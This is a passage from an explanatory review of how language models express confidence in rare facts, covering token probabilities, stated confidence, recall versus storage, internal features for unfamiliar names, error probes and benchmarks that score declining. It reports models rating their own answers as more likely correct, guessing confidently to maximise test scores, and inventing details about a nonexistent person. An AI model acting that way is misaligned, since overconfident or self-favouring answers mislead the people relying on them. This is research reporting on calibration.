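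The test's design offers a reasonable explanation for these results, though. Ravikumar thinks the models took the request for confidence as a request to rate how good each recommendation was, so a good recommendation for an obscure toy would get a high rating. The models also couldn't see the catalogue, so a real toy that the shop didn't list counted as a miss. When he changed the prompt to mention the business catalogue, Llama 3.3 70B's average confidence rose from 75 to 86 and Claude's fell from 67 to 53, although both models' recommendations became more accurate. Since the same change in wording moved the two models' confidence scores in opposite directions, the scores don't measure much about the facts.

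The checking was also imperfect. A language model matched recommendations to catalogue entries, and its results differed from a human's on about 22% of a sample of toys. Errors at that rate couldn't produce the gap between films and toys, but they make the smaller differences less certain.

#### Confidence in a model's own answers

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a four-option exam question with one option given as the answer, either in the model's own previous message or in the user's. They then asked how likely that answer was to be correct. On average, the models rated the same answer 18 percentage points more likely to be correct when it appeared to be their own. When they used a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", the difference was equivalent to 27 points.

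Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The totals averaged roughly 200% to 315% for answers in the model's own message and 135% to 245% for answers in the user's. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in answers in its own message, by 11 points for percentages and 22 for words.

The researchers inserted every answer option in turn, so the models hadn't chosen these answers, and the bias seems to come from where an answer appears in the conversation. Users can reduce the overconfidence, but not remove it, by presenting an answer as someone else's before asking about it. The study didn't separate common facts from rare ones, but it does show that an answer's place in the conversation, which is unrelated to how well supported the answer is, can shift stated confidence as much as a large difference in knowledge should.

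#### Hard and easy questions

Psychologists have long known that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changes less than their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found this hard-easy effect in 11 models. Across all tests, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

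One test asks a model to guess the age at which someone will die, given the person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model must also state the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability can be calculated from US life tables, so the researchers could vary the difficulty precisely. For a margin of one year, the models stated a probability of 34% on average, when the real figure was 10%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 81%, when the real figure was 92%.

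The researchers also calculated how quickly each model's overconfidence grows as the questions get harder. All but the smallest model guessed about as well as possible, so for them this slope is nearly a direct measure of how flat their confidence stays. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as much as it should, and a slope of 1 means it doesn't fall at all.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Average real probability | Slope |
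|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 57% | 54% | 0.05 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 54% | 54% | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 50% | 54% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72% | 54% | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 80% | 53% | 1.00 |

Claude Haiku 3 gave essentially the same confidence however hard the question was. The correlation between stated confidence and the real probability averaged 0.94 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.48 for the other models.

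This is encouraging, but it may not apply to rare facts. The prompt for a lifespan question gives the allowed margin, and answering within one year is clearly harder than answering within 20. But a question about a town hall's opening date doesn't show how many web pages mention that date. A reasoning model might infer that a small village is obscure, but these tests don't measure whether it does.

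### How a wrong answer gets a high probability

When a model states similar confidence on common and rare facts, that could be a habit of phrasing. It's harder to explain why token probability is sometimes high for wrong answers, since it comes from the same training as the model's knowledge. Ni and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is higher when its answer is popular and closely associated with the subject, whether or not the answer is right.

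Suppose someone asks who directed a little-known film. The training data may contain the director's name beside the title twice and the producer's name beside it twenty times. The model then gives the producer's name the highest probability and answers with it. That probability is also the model's confidence, and it doesn't show whether the name is linked to the film because that person directed it or for some other reason.

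The researchers put roughly 11,000 questions about film directors, 2,200 about song performers and 13,300 about basketball players' birthplaces to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. They measured popularity as the number of languages in which a person or place has a Wikipedia page, and association as the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both the subject and the model's answer.

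These measures overlap because famous people appear in many documents, alongside many other people. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations, which show how closely confidence follows one measure when the other two are held constant. The table covers only wrong answers from the three models they tested on all three sets.

| Questions | Model | Association between subject and answer | Popularity of the answer | Popularity of the subject |
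|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film directors | Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| | Qwen2 7B | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| | ChatGPT | 0.50 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Song performers | Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| | Qwen2 7B | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| | ChatGPT | 0.66 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Birthplaces | Llama 3 8B | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| | Qwen2 7B | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| | ChatGPT | 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.16 |

For films and songs, the models were more confident in a wrong answer when that answer often appeared alongside the subject. This effect was strong in ChatGPT and modest in the others. The answer's popularity had a less consistent effect. How often the answer and subject appeared together correlated with confidence about as strongly in the larger Qwen2.5 32B as in the 7-billion-parameter version.

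Birthplaces are an exception. Association has almost no effect there, probably because most players and cities hardly ever appear together. The models seem to have defaulted to big cities. ChatGPT's typical wrong city had Wikipedia pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the true birthplace, and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. Confidence rose slightly with the player's fame instead, which is also a mistake, because fame doesn't make a birthplace easier to guess.

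Ni and colleagues also say that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones or more closely associated with the subject. Their figures only partly support this. Wrong answers were clearly more popular for birthplaces and slightly more popular for songs, but not for the typical film, where ChatGPT's wrong director had Wikipedia pages in 5 languages, compared with 21 for the right one. These findings are correlational, and Wikipedia only approximates the models' training text.

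#### Correcting the confidence

The researchers then trained a small neural network to use an answer's token probability and the popularity measures to predict whether the answer was right. They trained it on half the questions and tested it on the rest. The table compares the network with other measures of confidence, with results averaged over models and question sets. The last column shows the share of answers that each measure correctly classified as right or wrong.

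| Measure | Average confidence in wrong answers | ECE | Correctly sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.765 | 0.356 | 77.1% |
| Token probability, rescaled | 0.305 | 0.038 | 77.1% |
| Token probability and popularity | 0.254 | 0.050 | 83.7% |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.317 | 0.150 | 76.7% |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.490 | 0.371 | 62.9% |

The main result is that confidence on wrong answers drops from 0.765 to 0.254, but about 90% of this drop comes from rescaling the token probability against known answers, without using popularity. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers, so popularity helps by better separating right answers from wrong ones.

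The gain is hard to use in practice, because someone who can count the Wikipedia pages that mention both a film and a director could probably look up who directed the film. When the models estimated popularity themselves, the share of correctly sorted answers rose only from 77.1% to 79.0%.

The table also suggests that token probability is more informative than its high average implies. Even without correction, a right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one about 84% of the time. Agreement between repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, and even before correction it gave wrong answers much lower scores than token probability did. Asking the model directly for its confidence was clearly the worst method.

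### When the wrong options are famous

If popularity pulls models towards wrong answers, adding famous wrong options to a multiple-choice question should make it harder. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* tests this on 22 open models. The researchers took questions from four existing sets and had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers for each question, from obscure to famous. They built several versions of each question. One has three randomly chosen wrong options, one has three wrong options more popular than the right answer, and one has three less popular. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views.

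When all the wrong options were famous, one model had a reported correlation of −0.89 between being right and the popularity of the option it chose. This correlation comes largely from the test's design. Every wrong option in that version is more popular than the right one, so every mistake counts as a preference for popularity.

Accuracy is a fairer test, and it barely changed for the smaller models. On one question set, Llama 3 8B scored 44.9% with random wrong options, 45.5% with famous ones and 44.9% with obscure ones. The researchers suggest that some famous options are so irrelevant that models can easily rule them out. Stronger models lost some accuracy when the wrong options were famous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. It isn't clear why stronger models were affected more.

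The models' confidence averaged between 0.54 and 0.59 whether they chose an obscure, middling or famous option, but their accuracy fell from 45% for obscure choices to 3% for famous ones. The low accuracy of famous choices is again mostly due to the design, because only 4% of the right answers in that set are famous. The models had no information about this, so their flat confidence is less of a failing than it seems. In another version, where the right option was "none of the above", the models chose it only 11% of the time and the most famous name 34% of the time. This fits the trouble that models tested by Kadavath and colleagues had with the same option years earlier.

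*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a related pull that doesn't depend on listed options. When a common fact and a rare one share much of their wording, a model may give the common one when asked for the rare one, as with the red and blue shoes in the PretrainRL example. If the teacher's village shares its name with a larger town, the model might give the opening date of the town's hall. According to the proposed law, the rate of such errors rises linearly with the logarithm of how much more common the dominant fact is. The rate also rises with model size, even though larger models recall more rare facts overall. Both can be true if larger models make fewer errors in total but a larger share of those errors are of this kind. The law predicts how often models make these errors but not how confident they will be.

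### Which kinds of confidence stay flat

| Kind of confidence | Models | Does it fall when support falls? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Base models | Probably, since it roughly matches accuracy |
| Token probability | Post-trained models up to 32 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 | Yes for films and songs, hardly at all for birthplaces, and too high on wrong answers in general |
| Agreement between repeated answers | The same post-trained models | Probably, since it is much lower on wrong answers, except where token probability is already extreme |
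| Stated confidence | Ordinary chat models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a recommender | Mostly not |
| Stated confidence | Reasoning models from 2025 | It falls with visible difficulty, but nobody here tested it on rare facts |

Ni and colleagues correlated confidence with association across all answers, right and wrong, for films, songs and birthplaces. Confidence rose with association for every model on films and songs, with partial correlations from 0.17 to 0.61. For birthplaces, the partial correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.19.

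Many models state roughly the same confidence for every fact, but their token probabilities vary. Post-training raises these probabilities for both right and wrong answers, but leaves much of the difference between them. The worst cases are rare facts where a related but wrong answer is better known and can get a high probability. For example, a film's title may appear more often beside its producer's name than its director's. When a rare fact has no such alternative, the model's answers are more likely to vary between samples and have lower probabilities, even if its wording is just as firm.

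There is much less evidence for current models. The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and neither test of these models compared confidence with real counts of training text. Most of the detailed work on token probabilities uses models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, partly because many companies don't let outsiders see the probabilities of their best models.

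## What a model stores but does not show in its answer

The measures of confidence so far all come from a model's output, so they can miss information inside the model. The model may have stored the right fact but failed to retrieve it, or its internal state may contain a sign that it doesn't recognise the subject, even though its answer reads like any other.

### Testing storage and recall separately

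Most tests treat a wrong answer the same way whether the model never learned the fact or learned it and couldn't retrieve it. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile to separate these cases, with ten tasks for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave every task to 13 models eight times with thinking (text that a model writes before it answers) and eight times without.

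One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. Two tasks test whether a model has stored this fact. In the first, the model has to continue the opening of Love and Money's Wikipedia page, which names the other three founders and is cut off after "along with bassist". In the second, the model gets nearly the same passage, ending with a question about the bassist's name. The model counts as having stored the fact if more than half of the replies it gives without thinking are right on either task.

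Four more tasks test recall by asking questions without the passage. Two ask for the bassist's name, one worded much like Wikipedia and one in everyday language. The other two are reversed, so the answer is the band's name. The model counts as knowing the fact only if more than half of its replies to each of the four questions are right. The last four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

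Suppose a model completes the passage correctly seven times out of eight and names Paterson six times out of eight, but names the band only twice. The fact counts as stored but not known. If the model passes all four questions with thinking, the fact has the profile "recall with thinking". The table gives all five profiles and the share of facts in each.

| Profile | Stored? | Passes all four questions? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
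|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 56.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

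GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models stored 95% to 98% of the facts. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but stored only 92%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro stored but failed to recall 26% of all the facts, and GPT-5 stored but failed to recall 34%.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. GPT-5 passed both questions about the second-named item (here, the bassist) for 83% of the facts it had stored, both reversed questions for 74%, and all four for only about 65%. Someone who wanted only the bassist's name would therefore see about half as many recall failures as the profiles suggest.

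The reversed questions show that a model can recognise an answer it can't produce. In multiple-choice form, they were no harder than the others for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine of them.

Larger size seems to have improved both storage and recall in the Gemma models. The smallest model directly recalled 6% of the facts it had stored, and the largest recalled 47%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger size adds storage but doesn't necessarily improve recall, because recall failures rose from 13% of all facts in the smallest model to 32% in the largest. But a model can only fail to recall facts it has stored, so failures can rise just because it stores more.

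### Most of the gap for rare facts is in recall

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. The results for Gemini 3 Pro are below. The last row is the second row plus the reported gains from thinking.

| | Popular | Rare | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
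| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that the model both stored and directly recalled about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. The rare-fact share would rise to only 63% if the model had stored rare facts as often as popular ones, but to 80% if it had recalled them as easily.

The recall gap was also much larger than the storage gap in nine other models, but not in the three smallest Gemma models. This suggests that weaker models more often have not stored the rare fact at all. The same may have been true of the 2022 models, whose accuracy was clearly lower on facts with fewer relevant documents.

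### Whether completing a passage proves storage

A model could complete a passage by guessing, so the researchers chose facts that are hard to guess. They also turned thinking off so that the model couldn't work out the answer in writing. These precautions are probably enough for a name like Bobby Paterson. The strongest models also still counted as storing nearly all the facts when they had to pass in 99% of replies instead of 50%.

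But the passages average 116 words and contain many clues, and stronger models are better at guessing from clues. Some of the measured improvement in storage could therefore come from better guessing. A good control would be passages about events after a model's training ended, because the model could complete those correctly only by guessing.

There is independent evidence that a model can store a fact but be unable to use it in an answer. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models trained on one fixed biography per person memorised the text but correctly answered under 10% of the questions about it.

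The limit to Wikipedia matters more, because developers probably favour even its least-viewed pages when they choose training text, and many other sites copy them. The researchers also dropped pages with summaries under 50 words, and obscure subjects tend to have short ones. A town hall's opening date that appears only on a parish website has far less support than any fact in this test. So the 95% to 98% applies to fairly prominent facts, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, and the share could be much lower for more obscure ones. In the smaller models that Huang and colleagues studied, the true answer to an obscure question often ranked far down the list, which could mean that those models hadn't stored it.

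### Why thinking helps recall

Thinking can help a model answer a question like "Who was the bassist?", even though there is nothing to work out. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made reasoning models more consistent, in that they more often gave the right answer in most of their eight tries. This suggests that thinking doesn't help only by making answers more varied, which would make one of them more likely to be right by luck. Three of the four Gemma models, which weren't trained to think in this way, became less consistent when asked to reason step by step.

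By thinking, the reasoning models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of those they hadn't stored. This suggests that thinking mostly helps models retrieve stored facts. The figure for facts they hadn't stored is based on very few cases, though. For Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, there were only about 40 such facts.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism, using models whose thinking can be switched on and off. They first replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. The table shows how often a single answer was right on two sets of 1,000 short factual questions.

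| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None (thinking off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Repeating a meaningless sentence produced most of the gain. Writing it only once helped less, so length itself matters, presumably because each extra token gives the model another round of computation. But on SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

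Gekhman and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the benefit to the content of the reasoning. They measured the chance that at least one of up to 100 answers is right, and repeated filler never matched real reasoning on that measure. To test whether the content helped, they extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the list back to the model with thinking off. The model did better with this list than with filler of similar length.

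In one example, Gekhman and colleagues asked the model to name the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking turned off, it gave a wrong name. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and named the tenth correctly. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the researchers supplied that list with the statement naming the tenth king removed. When they supplied filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. They call this effect of related facts factual priming, by analogy with the way one idea brings related ideas to mind in people.

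The model produces these related facts itself, so they can be false. On EntityQuestions, 71% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, but only 32% when at least one was false. Some of that gap exists because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained among answers to the same question. Keeping only the reasoning with correct facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. The researchers checked the facts by web search, so this method is more promising for training models than for answering from memory.

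Models may not yet make full use of reasoning to recall facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that reasoning models don't reason their best on trivia questions unless prompted to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or coding. Reinforcement learning improved their recall.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

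Recall seems to depend heavily on the subject's name. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes cells inside a language model that each respond to one person or thing. The researchers took 109 questions that the model could answer, replaced the name in each with "X", and activated the cell for the missing name. The model then gave the right answer at least once in five tries for 63% of the questions, compared with 2% when they activated the wrong cell. The 63% may be somewhat high because they tuned how strongly to activate the cell for each name.

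If recall starts from the name, a model's state just after reading a name may show whether it has anything to recall. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a sign in Gemma 2, a family of small open models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal state into simpler parts. The state at each token is a long list of numbers, x, and the autoencoder approximates it as

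x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction called a feature, each a is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Only a few features are active at once, and many of them correspond to something people can name.

The researchers asked the model for details about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a subject known if the model got at least two details right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. Then they looked for features that were active on one group and not the other. One feature in the 2-billion-parameter model is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Both features distinguish known from unknown subjects in all four categories.

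To test whether these features affect the answer, the researchers added a multiple of one feature's direction to the model's state as it processed the name. They used 100 questions about unknown subjects of each kind, with random features as a comparison. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer almost every time, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often than usual. Strengthening the "known" feature made it decline only slightly less often, but in one example the model invented details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. These were very strong interventions, since the added vector was about twice as large as the state. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

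The features came from the base model, but they also controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have linked an existing sign of unfamiliarity to refusal. The feature that marks a name as unknown also weakens the attention from later parts of the model to that name, which those parts normally use to retrieve details about it.

The model's answers reflected this sign poorly when the researchers asked directly whether it knew a name. It leaned towards "yes" on questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", even for unknown names. Strengthening the features moved these answers in the expected direction, but only a little. This could be one reason why stated confidence changes so little when a subject is obscure.

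### Declining by default

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how such features may lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to refuse or guess. The researchers traced which features contributed to particular replies, including replies about which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model doesn't recognise his name. When they used it simply to continue text, it answered pickleball. As an assistant, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him.

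A group of "can't answer" features makes the model more likely to apologize instead of answering. These features seem to be active by default when a user asks a question, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the name is familiar, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress them. For example, when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "basketball".

The interventions mostly supported this account. When the Anthropic researchers strengthened the "known" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they weakened the "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words like "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline to name Jordan's sport. The researchers also had to intervene strongly compared with the features' normal activity,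 so they think they have found only part of the mechanism.

This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the detail isn't. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it answered that it couldn't confidently name one. Several "known" features were weakly active in the Karpathy prompt. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

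This is a single example from a small 2024 model, but it fits the distinction between how popular a subject is and how well the training data supports a particular fact about it. A model trained on a lot of text about a composer will recognise the name, and that may be enough to switch off its tendency to decline, even if the text never said who the composer's landlord was. If so, a model is more likely to guess at an obscure detail when the subject is famous than when the subject is obscure.

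Newer models also have an internal signal of whether a name is familiar, but they differ in how much it affects whether they answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examined Bielik, a family of Polish language models, along with some others. A measure of the models' internal activity separated familiar from unfamiliar names almost perfectly, even at 1.5 billion parameters. Yet the Bielik models declined to answer only twice, both times in the 11-billion-parameter version. With the same prompts, Gemma 4 12B declined in all five tries for 28 of 42 obscure athletes, 24 of 42 invented ones and 7 of 42 well-known ones. So a model of similar size can use the signal to decide when to decline, though imperfectly. The internal measure also scored obscure and invented people similarly, so it can't show whether someone exists.

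### Predicting errors from internal states

Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether its answer will be right. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes used the model's state after the question but before the first word of the answer. They also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. A model's state therefore contains information about likely errors that its stated confidence leaves out.

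Other probes transfer badly. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors became substantially less accurate when moved from one set of questions to another, even a similar one, and that no method was best across models and tasks. A probe trained on questions about films may therefore not work on questions about birthdays.

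A probe may also succeed just by recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested for this on reasoning problems. Early in the reasoning, internal states added little to a prediction that already accounted for the question's difficulty, but they still helped to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. For rare facts, a probe that only recognised hard questions would still be useful. The teacher could learn from it not to trust the town hall's date, but not which of several dates was correct.

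There is little direct evidence on rare facts. The closest is a feature that Ferrando and colleagues describe in Gemma 2B's chat version and call "unknown". It responds to phrases such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", and it is more active before wrong answers than before right ones. On questions about films, cities and songs that the model didn't decline, the feature distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73, which is well above chance but not obviously better than simpler measures. In Ni and colleagues' tests, which used different models and questions, token probability alone ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 84% of the time, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.84.

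In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much a model's internal states add to the visible information. Their baseline combined the question, the answer's text, its token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers and stated confidence. When Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had to recall code numbers from catalogues of computer security weaknesses and attack techniques, adding internal states raised the AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. The gains were larger on multiple-choice questions about security, at 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama.

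The code numbers are arbitrary details, much like birthdays, but the test's design limits what the tiny gain can show about such details. The test counted an answer as wrong only if the code didn't exist, so a real code for the wrong weakness passed. The same codes could also appear in both the training and test data for the error detector. For Qwen, the code alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement. The result shows that a detector can spot a made-up code that has come up before without access to the model's internals, but not whether internal states could reveal a plausible wrong date for the town hall.

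The grading method can also make probes look better than they are. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models wrote conclusions from given premises. When the researchers graded by matching keywords, probes seemed to predict correctness well. With more careful grading, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, beat the probes by 12 to 13 points in a 4-billion-parameter model. That model often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. A wrong year looks just like a right one, so the visible text would probably help much less with rare facts.

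Even a good probe may miss some of the most convincing errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, a probe could detect a date that the model made up for an unknown town hall. It would have more trouble if the model named a film's producer instead of its director, because the model has learned to associate the producer's name with the film.

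## Tests of whether models decline to answer

An internal sign that a name is unfamiliar helps users only if the model acts on it, most simply by declining to answer. Many models rarely decline, and one likely reason is that most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing the year the town hall opened. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and declining earns nothing. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing earns

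0.2 − 0.8 × L.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Average score for a 20% guess | Score for declining | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.2 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.0 | 0 | 90% |

The last column is L / (1 + L), the chance of being right at which guessing and declining have the same expected score. Without a penalty for wrong answers, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than declining.

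In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench's grading guide may give "I don't know" fewer points than a fair answer with factual errors.

They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right but 76.8% wrong, almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower only because it declined more questions. When the prompt said that only right answers earn credit, it guessed nearly every time and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same prompt.

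Kalai and colleagues argue that such scoring helps hallucination persist, because developers choose models and training methods by their scores. This is plausible, but they show only what the scoring favours and don't test how developers respond to it.

### Telling a model what an error costs

They propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tested this on SimpleQA with four models, together with a consistency check. The model answers twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know".

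The table shows the results when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1 per wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

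The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It also missed many errors, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. About a third of the wrong answers remained for the first three models, and two-thirds for Claude, which declined about a third of the questions even without the check.

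The researchers then told the models how much credit they would earn for declining to answer, at levels equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. With one exception, the models declined more often as the penalty rose. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule without the check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the check raised the scores of all four models at every penalty.

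At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. The models were therefore overconfident in choosing when to answer, regardless of any confidence they might have stated.

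The check succeeded at every penalty, but at a penalty of zero, where declining is pointless, the researchers replaced it with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The check also needs three model calls instead of one, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users seldom say how bad a mistake would be.

### What the hallucination rate measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test that penalises wrong answers. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. GPT-5 wrote its 6,000 difficult questions from authoritative sources, and they cover 42 topics, including law, health and software. The models have no search tools, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

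A grading model labels each reply right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The test then reports three numbers:

accuracy = right / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The hallucination rate is therefore the share of wrong answers among all replies that weren't right. Readers can easily mistake it for the chance that an answer is wrong. The next table gives four results from November 2025, with the last two columns calculated from the published figures.

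| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four models, at 26%, but the answers it gave were the least likely to be right. It often declined to answer, which keeps the rate low, but it also had much less factual knowledge. More than half of the answers it gave were wrong, so the 26% is not the chance that an answer is wrong.

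Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the two most accurate models in the test, and both usually guessed when they didn't have the right answer. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, at only 4.8. Jackson and colleagues point out that a program that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36, and they suggest that a smaller penalty for wrong answers might be fairer.

### Knowing more and declining more

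Scores are now much higher. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, both the highest on the page. The 12-point difference means that about 12% of its replies were wrong. Since 21% weren't right, its hallucination rate (the share of that 21% that were wrong rather than declined) must be near 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding.

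These numbers aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, so the rise from 39% to 79% probably understates how much the best models' factual recall has improved. The Fable result is also for a system that can pass tasks to another model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5, safety filters did this for about 8% of tasks across its wider set of tests.

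Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The page's text doesn't give its accuracy, but the three highest net scores all belong to versions of Fable 5.2, and the third highest is 64. Carbon's net score can't be higher than that, so its accuracy is at most about 66%.

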